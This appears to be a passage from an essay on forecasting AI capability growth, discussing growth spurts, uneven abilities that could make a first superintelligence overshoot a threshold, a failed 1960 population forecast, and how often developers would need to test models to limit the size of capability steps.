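A period of acceleration could also be short. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall only from $100 million to $50 million. The acceleration stops when the part that AI can't improve accounts for most of the cost.

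Their distinction between narrow and broad capabilities matters even more for overshoot. The feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, so those could accelerate while the rest continue at their old pace. In the example with five abilities, suppose programming gains ten units a year from year 3 on. When errands reach expert level in year 6, the lead in programming will be 33 units instead of 6. An explosion confined to a few abilities could thus produce a very large overshoot in those abilities without making the crossing happen any sooner.

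An earlier forecast gives a reason not to trust any of these curves too far. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recalls that in 1960 three researchers fitted a runaway curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper. Chan and colleagues treat the infinity in their own model as the point where the model breaks down. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether an explosion is under way, because the outcome depends on what happens at levels that no system has reached.

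### What "as intelligent as we make it" adds to the forecasts

If "as intelligent as we make it" means only that developers cause an AI's abilities, we can't use it to predict how far past the threshold the first superintelligence would be, because developers can cause both small and large steps. It also becomes less clear who "we" are as AI does more of the research, because a system's abilities may then result mostly from the decisions of the system before it.

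If "as intelligent as we make it" means that developers control the level, the overshoot could be as small as they liked. They don't have that much control, but they could limit the size of a step by testing often. To stay within 2 points of the line if progress runs at 15 points a year, they would have to test a model in training about every seven weeks, or every five days if progress were ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may rise within a given period, which would also limit the size of each step.

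Frequent tests wouldn't reduce the leads that come from an uneven profile of abilities. Developers could reduce those leads only by holding back the abilities that are already ahead until the slowest one caught up. A company would have to stop improving its model at programming, which its customers pay for, because the model was still bad at errands. We can't learn from measuring AI whether companies or governments would accept that.

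If "as intelligent as we make it" means that AI has no natural level, the first superintelligence is about equally likely to overshoot the line by any amount up to the full size of the step that crosses it. The average overshoot is then half a step, or about 2 index points at the current pace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that progress can also become self-amplifying at any level of capability, and can do so before anyone sees it accelerate. This could happen while AI is still worse than people at many tasks, only long after the first superintelligence, or never.
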